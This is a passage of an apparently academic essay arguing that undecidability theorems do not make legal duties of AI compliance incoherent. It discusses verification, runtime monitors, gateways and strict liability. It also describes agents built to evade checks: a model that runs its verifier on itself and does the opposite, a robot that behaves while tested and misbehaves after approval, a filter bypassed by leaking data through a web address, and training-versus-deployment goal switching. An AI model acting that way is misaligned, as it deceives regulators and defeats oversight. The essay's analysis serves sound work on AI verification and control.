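Step 4 is tempting because, without a universal test, it may seem that nobody can be sure about the system in front of them. Rice's theorem does not imply this. The theorem supports the first of the following statements, while the argument needs something like the second:

- For every test, there is a system on which the test fails.
- There is a system on which every test fails.

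Undecidability results show that no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every AI system, whether it complies. It does not follow that there is a system whose compliance no algorithm can correctly determine. If any algorithm counts as a test, no such system exists, because either an algorithm that always prints "compliant" or one that always prints "non-compliant" will be right about any given system. But a regulator wants a verdict supported by good reasons, so the argument would have to show that nobody can give such reasons for the particular system the provider wants to sell.

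The ordinary payments agent described earlier can send money only through a protected checking routine. A second agent writes new programs for itself and runs them with the password to the firm's bank account. Rice's theorem applies to a class of programs that contains both agents, but the first can still be proved to obey the payment rule. Perhaps nobody can say what the second will do. The provider chooses which agent to build, and a duty to demonstrate compliance gives it a strong reason to choose the first.

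If the lack of a universal test made guarantees impossible, a law requiring cash registers to add correctly would also be incoherent. Adding prices correctly is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no universal test for it exists. Yet an engineer can prove that a particular adding routine is correct.

Several works that stress the impossibility result also accept its limits. Fox notes that Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for every function, but not verdicts on particular ones, and Brennan accepts that one can decide compliance for some systems on some inputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) centres on this distinction. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether all its outputs meet a given standard, and it stresses the word "arbitrary". A developer can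 start with a finite stock of components that provably meet the standard, combine them in ways that provably preserve it, and so obtain infinitely many compliant systems. For example, a developer can attach the payments routine to any component that reads invoices and plans payments, and each resulting agent will obey the rule as long as money can't leave by another route.

The difference is easy to miss, even for specialists. In proving that some traits outside Rice's theorem are also undecidable, Fox supposes that for each number n there is a test for machines with n internal states, and infers that a single test handles every n. But separate tests for each number do not guarantee one test for all of them. (The result itself is true, as the rule about even numbers of lines shows.)

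Buono (2026) argues in *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* that a single sorting program can be certified, because the certificate covers only that algorithm and rewritten versions of it, whereas a uniform method for certifying quite different algorithms would conflict with Rice's theorem. Buono also claims that nobody could certify a fast program for SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, because such a program would lead to fast programs for a huge family of other problems. This does not follow, because a proof about one program can have enormous consequences without providing a test that works on every program.

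### Systems that can run any program

Alfonseca and colleagues' argument seems to escape this objection, because it applies to a single machine. They model a superintelligence as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. Containment requires a control procedure that stops R from running on D if this would harm humans and allows it otherwise. No algorithm can do this for every program, by much the same reduction as for the payments agent. They then assume that a superintelligence can itself run any program and has at least one operation that harms humans. So even for one fixed R, no algorithm can determine for every D whether R will do harm.

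That is correct, but the undecidable question is *which* inputs lead to harm, while a guarantee of safety depends on whether *any* input does. Suppose a payments agent runs whatever program a supplier attaches to an invoice and gives that program direct access to the bank account. No algorithm can determine, for every possible invoice, whether it will cause a forbidden payment. But a regulator can easily tell that the agent cannot be relied on to obey the rule, because a supplier can attach a one-line program that pays out 50,000 euros. In the same way, the assumptions of Alfonseca and colleagues imply that their machine would harm humans on some inputs, so a law that required a guarantee of safety would exclude it.

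Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment also requires more than safety. The control procedure must let through everything harmless, so it must be complete as well as sound. A regulator concerned only with preventing harm could accept a procedure that blocks too much. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that the necessary restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. They argue that formal verification, which proves mathematically that programs are correct, works only for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. A machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would need powerful sensors and a general programming language.

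This is a serious point about usefulness, but a provider can restrict what a program does without restricting what it computes. The payments agent could run any program that arrives with an invoice, as long as the program can move money only through the checking routine. Harm to humans is much harder to prevent this way. A machine that can only send text may still persuade someone to do something terrible, and nobody has a precise list of the actions that count as harm. The section on mathematical proof discusses this problem of vagueness.

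To show how hard individual cases can be, Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", tiny programs that leave as many symbols as possible on their tape before they stop. At the time, nobody had proved whether about 40 programs with five working states ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the question for all five-state programs with a computer-checked proof, although there is still no method that works for programs of every size.

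McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, claims that Rice's theorem limits three kinds of tool. McCann is right that a tool that analyses programs before they run cannot determine in general whether they will violate a policy. McCann also claims that a *runtime monitor*, a separate mechanism that watches a system's actions and can block them, cannot determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will be a violation. This is true of a monitor that has to predict the action, but a monitor that sees each action before it takes effect doesn't have to predict it. When an agent requests a payment of 50,000 euros, for example, the monitor can read the amount and look for an approval. McCann's third claim is that content filters cannot determine in general whether an output breaks a policy. As McCann's own discussion makes clear, a filter that checks outputs one at a time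 has trouble because nobody can define "harmful" precisely, not because of Rice's theorem.

Under McCann's proposed solution, programs would only describe the actions they want in structured requests, and a single gateway would check each request and carry out the permitted ones. According to the paper, this works at a level where Rice's theorem does not apply. More accurately, the theorem still applies to the class of all agents, but it is easy to prove that an agent behind a gateway complies.

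The proof holds only if the gateway covers every route to the outside world. In an example of McCann's, a filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive data, and the agent leaks the data by putting it into a web address and opening the page. A payments agent with a company credit card could bypass its gateway just as easily. Finding all such routes may take a lot of work, but it involves only one system's connections and does not require a universal test.

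### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about an AI system may be of little use if the system soon changes. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concedes that one can verify a fixed system at one moment, but asks whether the certificate still holds after the system modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as an operation that turns one program's text into its successor's, and argues that no algorithm can determine, for every system certified as safe, whether the successor will also be safe. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general. On this view, a supervisor would not solve the problem, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and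 need its own supervisor.

Suppose the payments agent rewrites its invoice-reading code every night but cannot change the routine that sends money. It obeys the payment rule at the start, and each rewrite preserves everything the proof depends on. By induction, the agent obeys the rule after any number of rewrites. Its behaviour still keeps changing, since it may now pay invoices in formats it couldn't read last month. Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion is therefore false if it is about particular systems, although no single method can determine which self-modifying systems will stay safe. The routine doesn't need to be as intelligent as the agent, because it only compares an amount with a limit and checks an approval.

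Gumbau Mezquita could answer that an agent with a part it cannot alter is not fully general. That may be true, but the law can require a provider to give up full generality. A provider that wants every part of its agent to be open to change could instead install each rewrite only after it has been approved by a sound checker that the agent cannot alter. The checker would fail to approve some harmless improvements.

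### Submissions built to deceive

Providers can choose agents that are easy to verify, but a regulator has to deal with whatever they submit. Some submissions may come from people who want to fool it, so a defender of the argument could say that the regulator needs a universal test after all. Melo and colleagues describe a model, much like the earlier self-checking agent, that would defeat any supposed universal verifier. The model runs the verifier on its own text, then acts misaligned if the verdict is "aligned" and aligned if the verdict is "misaligned".

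The trick works only because the verifier has to choose between "aligned" and "misaligned". A regulator can add a third verdict, "not shown", and refuse every agent that receives it. A sound checker never approves the deceptive model, so the model behaves well but cannot legally be sold. The regulator can refuse it without detecting the deception or understanding how the model works, just as a driving examiner can fail a candidate who refuses to start the car without finding out whether the candidate can drive.

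Tests of limited length are much more vulnerable. Gumbau Mezquita argues that every limited verification scheme that never rejects correct evidence will keep certifying some evolving system that keeps breaking the rule, and considers schemes that do reject correct evidence an even plainer failure. But a regulator worried about deceptive providers may reasonably choose a scheme that sometimes rejects correct evidence, since it can at least be sound.

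The reply has more force when a law takes away the regulator's option to refuse. If every compliant agent has a legal right to approval, the regulator cannot turn an agent away merely because nobody has shown that it complies. Or a law might let an agent onto the market unless the regulator proves a violation within, say, 90 days. A dishonest provider could then build an agent that waits 91 days before breaking the rules, and if the regulator can't work out from the agent's text what it will do, the agent goes on sale. In both cases the legislature's choice of procedure creates the difficulty, and the legislature could remove it by requiring the provider to demonstrate compliance.

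Someone trying to deceive a regulator can also attack the assumptions behind a sound proof. They might submit one program and run another, or forge approvals. Regulators need inspections and secure record-keeping to guard against this kind of fraud. Even a universal test would not prevent it, because the test would be applied to the wrong program.

Honest providers face a related problem. A modern language model is produced by training, and the company may understand the result little better than a regulator does. Melo and colleagues discuss how a large model might pursue the intended objective during training and switch to a different one in use. But the company's model is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem does not show that a proof about it is impossible, however large and obscure it is. If the company cannot find a proof, it may be able to put the model behind a checking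 routine or use something simpler. Otherwise it may have to keep the product off the market. That could be a heavy burden, and a law that imposed it could be a bad law, but the demand would still be coherent.

### The demands the argument defeats

The argument defeats only one of the four kinds of demand, the demand for a universal test. For example, a statute might require an authority to approve every agent that will never make a forbidden payment, refuse every other agent and always reach a decision. No authority could be sure of complying, and human experts would not help if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true. As Fox explains, the thesis holds that a Turing machine with enough time and memory can compute anything that a physical process can. The known laws of physics support the thesis, but it is not a theorem.

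None of the enacted laws described earlier contains such an order, but a legislature could write one by accident. One article might give every compliant agent a right to approval, another might forbid approving violators, and a third might require the authority to decide every application. Each provision seems reasonable by itself, but together they require a checker that is sound, complete and certain to finish. The authority can carry out its duties if the legislature lets it refuse agents that the provider has not shown to be compliant.

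The argument does not defeat a duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the law accepts only mathematical proof, because each provider has to prove compliance only for its own agent. The theorems still imply that, for any fixed and trustworthy standard of proof, some compliant agents will fail to meet it. A provider whose agent is, or might be, one of these can build and sell a different agent.

Obligations of means and of result are also unaffected, because neither requires determining in advance what the agent will do. An obligation of means concerns the provider's precautions, and a provider breaches an obligation of result only if a violation occurs.

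## Whether the theorems apply to actual AI systems

The second step in the argument against guaranteed compliance was that any program might be an AI system. But actual AI systems run on physical computers, and many can do much less than an arbitrary program, so some questions about their behaviour may be decidable.

### Finite machines and the time-limit theorem

The halting problem concerns programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it runs without outside input, then within 2^m steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A payments agent on this machine that hasn't made a forbidden payment within 2^m steps never will. If the agent receives invoices as it runs, a checker can start from the agent's first state, list every state that the next piece of input could lead to, and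 do the same for each new state until it finds no more. This search takes longer but still ends, because the number of states is finite. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a universal test for the agents that fit on a given machine.

This kind of search is practical for very small machines. Pérez-Acle exactly classified all 2,744 three-state machines of a simple kind, but there are more than five million such machines with five states. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. A machine with only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 states, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has nearly 40 billion digits.

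A clever checker doesn't have to visit every state. The proof that the ordinary payments agent obeys its rule took a paragraph, however much memory the agent has. But Pérez-Acle's time-limit theorem shows that no checker can find such a short cut for every agent. Suppose a checker always correctly determines whether an agent makes a forbidden payment within its first T steps. A programmer can then write this agent:

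*Run the checker on this agent's own text, with time limit T. If the checker approves, pay 50,000 euros without approval. Otherwise do nothing.*

If the checker reached a verdict well within T steps, the agent would have time to do the opposite, and the verdict would be wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore run for about T steps on this agent, up to a constant factor for the extra work of running one program inside another. The agent stays short even when T is enormous, because its code only has to include the number T. Setting T to 2^m covers everything an m-bit machine can do without outside input, so an always-correct checker for such machines needs on the order of 2^m steps in the worst case. The checker also needs roughly as much memory as the machines it checks.

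Pérez-Acle tested this on eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran each agent for the full limit was always right. A checker that ran the agent for half the limit was wrong every time, and so was one that searched the agent's text for the forbidden instruction.

Perfect checking is practical when the time limit is short. If an agent can run for only an hour, a regulator can run it for an hour and watch, and no method of reading the program's text is much faster for every agent. An agent that handles invoices for ten years might take ten years to check this way, and the check would cover only one possible sequence of invoices. The objection that computers are finite is correct, but it makes a universal test possible only in principle.

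### Hard programs are rare unless someone writes them

Ordinary payments software doesn't run a checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Pérez-Acle's 2.2 million random programs give some idea of how programs behave when nobody has designed them to defeat a test. At every program length, at least half of the programs that broke the rule had done so by the sixth step. Among violators with four instructions, 99% had broken it by the third step, and among those with 24 instructions, 99% had by the 21st. A 64-step test missed only two of roughly 35,000 violators, and the latest violation in the sample came at step 123.

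Longer programs tended to violate the rule later, so no fixed test length is enough for programs of every size. But late violations were rare, which suggests that the main obstacle is programs written to defeat the test. A regulator who trusts a program's developer can learn a lot from running it.

It is harder to say how much the regulator can learn about commercial software. A random program of 24 instructions usually reaches its forbidden instruction quickly or not at all. But a payments agent may contain code that runs only at the end of the financial year, or when a supplier changes currency. A mistake in that code could stay hidden for months, even if nobody meant to hide it.

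Longer tests also help with some rules more than others. Pérez-Acle tested a confidentiality rule, under which a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. Even the longest tests rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs. These programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other whenever the test ended.

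### One pass through a neural network

Most current AI systems contain a neural network, which takes an input, such as an image, as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its numbers by weights that are fixed after training, adds up the results and applies a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One pass through the network takes a known number of operations and always ends.

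It is also decidable whether a ReLU network can give a forbidden output for some input in a given range. Each ReLU unit either passes its number on or outputs zero. Once a checker fixes which units do which, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether it allows the forbidden output. The checker can try every combination in turn, but n units can have up to 2^n of them. Each network in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, has only 300 units, and 2^300 is again about 2 × 10^90.

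Better methods avoid most of these combinations, but probably no method is fast for every network, because finding a violation in a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed violation. It also means that a fast method for finding violations in every network would give a fast method for every other problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, including SAT, the problem about logical formulas in Buono's argument. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, but this is unproved.

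SAT formulas translate quite directly into neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test questions that Edoardo Manino built this way. Each variable in the formula becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU unit can check a condition such as "a or b or not c", since ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Other units detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The complete network can give a particular output exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. Anyone who could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve SAT.

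NP-completeness, like undecidability, concerns the worst case, and verification tools do well on many networks. In the 2026 competition, thirteen tools worked on 3,373 questions in the main track, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving that the network obeyed the rule in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and other trained numbers). The winner scored 2,344 out of 2,400 points, and each of the 24 sets of questions was worth 100, so it must have settled at least some of the 18 questions about VGGNet16. But finding a violation also counts as settling a question, so the score doesn't show that the winner proved that the network satisfied any of the properties tested. The next largest network had 68 million parameters, but only five inputs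 could vary. Large open language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters as VGGNet16.

The questions were also narrow. Those about VGGNet16 concerned whether small changes to a particular image could make the network misclassify it. One set of questions concerned two vision transformers, image classifiers that share their basic design with language models. Its organisers kept both networks small, at no more than 76,000 parameters each, because vision transformers are hard to verify. Verification can fail even on networks trained to make it easier. In a test by the organisers of one set of questions, α,β-CROWN failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 questions about six such networks within 1,000 seconds per question.

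Nearly a third of the main-track questions came from a set partly motivated by an EU rule that chatbots must disclose that they are not human. These questions concerned two networks of about 4,000 parameters each. One helps recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small network then classifies. A proof shows that the small network correctly classifies every list in a certain range. It doesn't show that the language model will turn every way of asking the question into a list in that range, or that the chatbot will then answer truthfully. A provider could honestly tell a regulator that it had verified a network for this duty and still be far from proving that the chatbot complies.

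### Language models that generate text step by step

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It chooses each token in a separate pass over the text so far. Each pass ends, but the number of passes may have no limit. If there is no limit, the question of whether the model will ever write a particular word looks much like the printing problem, which Turing proved undecidable.

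Whether the question is undecidable depends on whether language models are *Turing-complete*, meaning that for every program, some language model can carry out the same computation. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that weighs all the tokens in its input against one another. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers are Turing-complete if they can write out intermediate steps before they answer.

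Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that this proof and many similar ones describe a family of models rather than one real model. A real model has a fixed context window (the amount of text it can read at once) and calculates with a fixed number of digits. The proofs assume that the window, the number of digits or both can grow with the length of the text. They therefore show that a suitable model exists for each length, not that one model works for all lengths. Fox's argument about machines with n internal states had a similar gap.

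However, the required precision can grow very slowly. Brösamle and Eckstein's *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction in which it grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation's length. For a computation of 2^64 steps, that double logarithm (to base 2) is 6. A fixed model still cannot run every program forever, but limited precision may not prevent very long computations.

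Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete, even if it can read texts of any length. It can't even do all of ordinary arithmetic. In a very long sum such as 1 + 1 + ... + 1, the numbers that mark each token's position begin to repeat and the influence of some tokens gets rounded to zero, so the model eventually gives the same answer to two sums of different lengths. Unlimited precision doesn't completely solve the problem, because the effect of changing one token still shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. A model that must always prefer the right token by some fixed margin will therefore fail on some long sums.

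What a real system can compute depends heavily on the software around the model, which determines what happens when the text outgrows the window. Cui and colleagues worked out the computing power of several arrangements. Standard theorems then show which questions an algorithm can decide about all systems of each kind:

| What happens to long texts | Computing power | Does the system break the rule on this input? | Does it break the rule on any input? |
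|---|---|---|---|
| The model replaces older text with a short summary | A fixed amount of memory | Decidable | Decidable |
| The window slides along the text, and new tokens go at the end | Memory in proportion to the input | Decidable | Undecidable |
| The model reads and writes outside memory, or runs code | Any program | Undecidable | Undecidable |

In the second arrangement, the system has only finitely many possible states for any given input, so a checker can test that input by running the system until it stops or repeats a state. But inputs can be of any length, and no algorithm can determine for every such system whether some input leads to a violation. A regulator usually wants to know whether such an input exists, since nobody knows in advance which invoices will arrive.

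A provider can make both questions decidable by limiting the length of inputs and outputs, as commercial services normally do. Trying every input is still infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different inputs of 1,000 tokens.

### Agents that run code and use outside memory

Besides a language model that writes text, the payments agent needs a memory for earlier invoices and ways to look up suppliers and send payment requests. Its developer may also let it write small programs to add up figures. Qiao and colleagues proved that agents of this general kind are Turing-complete even with fixed precision. Their agent has an external memory and two transformers. One transformer determines whether to continue, and the other computes what to write to memory next. A few simple tools fetch text from memory and put the results back. To simulate a given program, the agent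 carries out one step in each cycle, so neither transformer has to do a long calculation all at once.

Cui and colleagues point out that an agent that can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever language model it contains, because Python already is. Limits on what language models can compute therefore do little to make a universal test for agents possible.

The finite-memory objection is also weaker here. An agent with access to cloud storage can rent more memory whenever it runs out, so a checker has no fixed number m to start from. The world's storage is finite, but a bound based on it would be useless.

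Turing-completeness describes what suitable agents could compute, and is little guide to how reliably a trained agent will compute it. Qiao and colleagues gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic problems with up to 30 operations. Each model either answered in one go or worked as an agent that carried out one operation at a time. On the longest problems, the agents' accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher. But the agent built on one of the models, GLM4.5-air, still got nearly 17% of all the problems wrong, and some of its errors were in simple arithmetic or the order of operations. A regulator therefore can't assume that such an agent will faithfully carry out a program it is given, even if the program is provably safe.

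Step 2 of the argument is therefore true, for practical purposes, of agents that can run any code for any length of time. But a protected checking routine can still make a particular agent provably compliant.

### Robots that never stop

Rice's theorem was originally about programs that take an input and return an output. A delivery robot or a driverless car instead keeps reading its sensors and responding to them for as long as it is switched on. In *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) proved a version of the theorem for such machines and gave compliance with the law as an example of a property that no algorithm can decide.

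In this model, a robot repeats a cycle of reading its sensors, computing and acting. Each cycle has to finish within a fixed number of instructions, so the robot can't hang. Its behaviour is the set of all endless sequences of sensor readings and responses it could produce, and the behaviour has a property only if every sequence in the set does.

The proof uses a robot that carries out a few steps of an unrelated program in each cycle and changes its behaviour if that program ever stops. This requires that the robot can run any program over many cycles, or have an outside computer do so. It also requires that any robot can be combined with one that does nothing, so that the combined robot starts or stops acting when some condition changes. The theorem would not cover a family of robots whose software allowed no such additions.

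There is also an assumption about the rule, which Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call regularity. It has two parts:

- If a sequence of actions breaks the rule, it must still break the rule when a period of doing nothing comes first.
- If doing nothing for ever breaks the rule, it must still do so when any period of activity comes first.

The payment rule is regular, because waiting doesn't excuse an unapproved payment and an agent that does nothing never makes one. Not every legal duty is regular, although Wiedermann and van Leeuwen state that being legal is easily seen to be. If the law forbids payments during an agent's first week of operation, a payment on the second day breaks the rule, but the same payment after seven idle days does not. A duty to send the auditor one test message fails the second condition, since an agent that has sent the message can do nothing from then on. Compliance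 with these duties is still undecidable in general, but proving this requires a reduction designed for the particular rule.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also considered a tester who can read the robot's whole program, choose what it senses and watch how it responds. The tester must answer yes or no after a finite time, and a robot that fails must fail whichever test the tester chooses. They proved that no tester of any kind, including a human expert or an algorithm, can always be right. This result doesn't require the robot to be able to run every program.

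This is because the robot can find out the verdict and act on it. It behaves well during the test, then breaks the rule if the tester approves the robot. Even a perfect understanding of the program wouldn't help, because the tester's answer determines what the robot does next. A payments agent might not see a regulator's report, but it could infer from its access to a real bank account that the regulator had approved it. As with other deceptive submissions, the regulator can refuse approval without declaring that the agent will break the rule.

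Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their results also rule out "ethical governors", mechanisms that stop a running robot from acting unethically. This conclusion goes too far, as does McCann's claim about runtime monitors, because a mechanism that can block an action doesn't have to predict it. Their other recommendation, to design robots to be correct by construction, is compatible with the theorems.

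### Classification and learning with real numbers

Another impossibility argument is based on the difference between quantities that can vary continuously, such as length, temperature and brightness, and the finite strings of digits that digital computers work with. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* that this difference can make some legal requirements, such as transparency and a right to explanation, impossible to satisfy on digital hardware.

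The theorems use a standard definition of computing with real numbers, in which an algorithm receives better and better approximations of the input and must produce an answer to any requested accuracy. Suppose an algorithm must classify a temperature as "above 100 degrees" or "not above 100 degrees". If the true temperature is exactly 100, the approximations may be 100.1, 100.01, 100.001 and so on. The algorithm can never safely answer "not above", because the true temperature could still be slightly over 100. After receiving 100.001, for example, it can't rule out 100.0005. So no algorithm can classify every temperature correctly.

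Boche and colleagues state this result for any classification in which two classes come arbitrarily close together, but it holds only if the boundary itself is a possible input. If the temperature could be anything except exactly 100 degrees, the algorithm could wait until the approximation was good enough to classify it. In most tasks with continuous inputs, nobody can exclude the boundary, so the result still applies.

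Their second result concerns learning algorithms that try to recover a neural network from training examples it produced. For every such algorithm and every number of examples, there is a network on which the algorithm fails, whichever examples it receives. The parameters it finds always differ by more than a chosen amount from those of every network that computes the same function. But the learned network might still give almost the same answers as the original, which is what matters to most users. Like the earlier undecidability results, the theorem shows that each algorithm fails on some network, not that all algorithms fail on the same one.

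Rounding removes both obstacles, at least formally. If all inputs have a fixed number of decimal places and lie within a limited range, there are finitely many possible inputs, and a program can store the right class for each in a table. The table would need 2,001 entries for temperatures between 0 and 200 degrees in steps of a tenth, but for an image with 150,528 input values and 256 levels each, the number of entries would have more than 362,000 digits.

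Boche and colleagues also prove that with whole-number parameters, some algorithm can recover any network of a given design from suitable examples. This result has limited practical use because the examples may be chosen to suit the network. One example can be enough if its input encodes the network as a number, but real training data contains no such input.

Rounding an input can also change its class. For example, a temperature slightly above 100 degrees may become exactly 100, and so move from "above" to "not above". Boche and colleagues show that if a classification is not computable, no algorithm can always determine whether rounding has changed an input's class. A practical version of this problem arose in the verification competition, where violations very close to a boundary could appear or disappear depending on how the software rounded its calculations. Ladner and colleagues therefore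 checked them all with the same software and a fixed tolerance.

A legislature can often avoid the difficulty by stating its rule in terms of rounded values. Payments come in whole cents, so an agent can always tell whether one exceeds 10,000 euros. A safety rule can likewise refer to an approved thermometer's reading to one decimal place. The reading may be slightly wrong, but the people who write the rule can decide how much error to accept.

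The conclusion about the AI Act depends mostly on how Boche and colleagues define trustworthiness. They require verifiably correct results on every input, a definition they call "rather strict". The Act's standards of appropriate accuracy and sufficient transparency are much looser. A system that misclassifies a few temperatures within a thousandth of a degree of the boundary could easily be accurate enough for the Act.

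In a companion paper, *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2024), Boche, Fono and Kutyniok suggest that computers working directly with continuous quantities might in theory provide guarantees that digital ones can't. Whether anyone could build hardware with these advantages is an open question. They also concede that human intelligence, considered as an algorithm, would presumably fail the same test, and that driverless cars might come into general use simply because they have fewer accidents than human drivers.

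## Whether a law may demand what cannot be verified in advance

A legislature that bans unapproved payments will never have a practical test that covers every case. That alone may not make the ban incoherent, because a law can be incoherent in several ways and undecidability has little to do with most of them.

### Four faults in a law

Two duties contradict each other when nobody can perform both. If one article requires the provider of the payments agent to delete the agent's invoices after a year, and another requires the provider to keep them for five years, the provider will break the law whatever it does. A single duty can also be impossible on its own, such as a duty to publish next year's payments today.

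Someone may also be able to fulfil a duty even though nobody can know beforehand that they will. The Goldbach agent may well obey the payment rule for ever, but a provider that switches it on can't be sure. Finally, a duty can be too vague to follow. A provider required to make its agent pay invoices "responsibly" can't tell what it has to do.

Undecidability mainly limits what people can know beforehand. It makes a legal duty impossible to fulfil only when the law requires someone to build a test that gives the right answer for every possible program.

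People subject to a law may find it hard to tell whether it is unclear or impossible to comply with. Canadian competition law requires companies to back up certain environmental claims with adequate testing. Double Aspect's *Protecting Consumers from the Rule of Law* (2025) argues that many companies prefer to make no such claims because they cannot ensure that a court will find them robust enough. The law professor Jennifer Quaid considers the standard in the regulator's guidelines "pretty low", but guidelines are not law. Double Aspect raises both possibilities, lack of clarity and outright impossibility. The problem seems more likely to be lack of clarity, since a list of accepted tests would remove most of the doubt. Such a list would not help the provider of the Goldbach agent, because the payment rule is already clear.

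### Fuller on commanding the impossible

The legal maxim *lex non cogit ad impossibilia* holds that the law compels no one to do the impossible. Courts mostly use it to excuse people from duties that events have made impossible. Similarly, an English court in 1863 released the owners of a music hall from a contract to hire it out for concerts because the hall had burned down. A ban on unapproved payments is different, since anyone can obey it by not running a payments agent.

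The best-known argument behind the maxim is in Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1969), first published in 1964. Fuller, an American legal philosopher, described eight ways in which a ruler can try to make law and fail. One is requiring the impossible. Others include keeping rules secret, applying them to past conduct, and making them contradictory or impossible to understand. Fuller saw law as the enterprise of governing people's conduct by rules, so a rule that nobody can follow fails at its only purpose. He also thought such a rule insults the people it governs. In a passage reproduced in Catholic University of America's *Lon Fuller on "The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality"*, he wrote that ordering someone to do the impossible conveys "your indifference to his powers of self-determination".

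Fuller rejected the comparison between a law that demands the impossible and a good teacher who asks for more than the pupils can do. The teacher can praise pupils for how far they got, but an official who finds that somebody has failed to do the impossible must either punish a person who couldn't help it or ignore the failure and so teach everyone that the law need not be taken seriously.

Fuller's argument counts against an order to build a universal test for the payment rule. Officials given that order could not comply, and unlike a provider, they could not avoid the duty by leaving the market. Whether the argument also counts against rules for providers depends on Fuller's view of people who cause harm despite taking every care.

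### Strict liability

Lawyers call liability strict when care is no defence. It is the usual way to enforce an obligation of result.

Fuller saw strict liability as a way of demanding the impossible, and was most troubled by strict criminal liability, which can make criminals of careful and innocent people. But he accepted a version of strict liability in private law, the law of compensation and contracts. For example, a company that blasts rock with dynamite may have to pay for any damage to nearby houses, even if nobody was careless. We can think of this as a surcharge on blasting rather than an order to prevent every accident.

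On this view, the law must define clearly which activities carry the surcharge. If every activity carried it, Fuller thought, the law could no longer settle who caused a loss. When a rejected lover reads a sad poem and kills himself, one could blame the poet, the woman who rejected him, or the teacher who interested him in poetry. A law for AI agents would therefore have to specify who pays when the model, the software around it and the firm's own settings all contribute to a bad payment.

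Fuller also described the risks that justify such liability as foreseeable, and said a business can count them as "an actuarial cost". An insurer doesn't need to know whether a particular agent will ever break the payment rule, only roughly how often agents like it do. After a few years of claims, the insurer could set a premium even for agents that nobody can prove compliant. For a new kind of system, there may be no record to go by, which makes the surcharge closer to a gamble.

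Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, argued that Fuller had misdescribed the problem with strict liability. A blaster who damages a house could usually have avoided the damage, for example by buying less dynamite, but had no way to make sure of avoiding it. In Gardner's terms, strict liability fails to provide assurance. The provider of an unpredictable payments agent is in the same position, because the agent may never make a forbidden payment, and the provider could have sold a simpler one.

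A law is still flawed if people cannot be sure in advance that they will comply with it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought criminal law should let people foresee when it will punish them, so that they can choose whether to obey. Strict liability takes away some of that choice, and Gardner accepts this criticism. People who object to strict rules for unpredictable AI therefore have a real complaint about fairness and guidance, but not about logical impossibility.

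Gardner gives two reasons why the complaint against strict liability is weaker in private law. The first is that somebody has to bear the loss. If an agent makes an unapproved payment of 50,000 euros and the provider isn't liable, the firm loses the money, so protecting the provider puts the firm at greater risk. If a court spares a defendant a criminal fine, no victim has to pay it instead. The second reason is that strict liability usually applies to activities people can avoid. A company can avoid liability for blasting damage by not blasting, and a provider can decline to sell agents that control bank accounts.

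In the essay, Gardner also responds to Stephen Smith, a legal theorist who denies that strict duties can be taken literally. Consider a duty not to enter someone's land without permission, which even a careful person can breach. Smith argues that this can only be a duty to go to every possible length to avoid entering, which would give people a reason never to leave home. Gardner replies that the duty is simply not to enter, and that a person who stays off the land without trying has fully performed it.

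The argument that guaranteed compliance is incoherent relies on a step like Smith's. It treats "the agent must never make an unapproved payment" as "the provider must establish beforehand that the agent never will".

### Rules that demand technology nobody has

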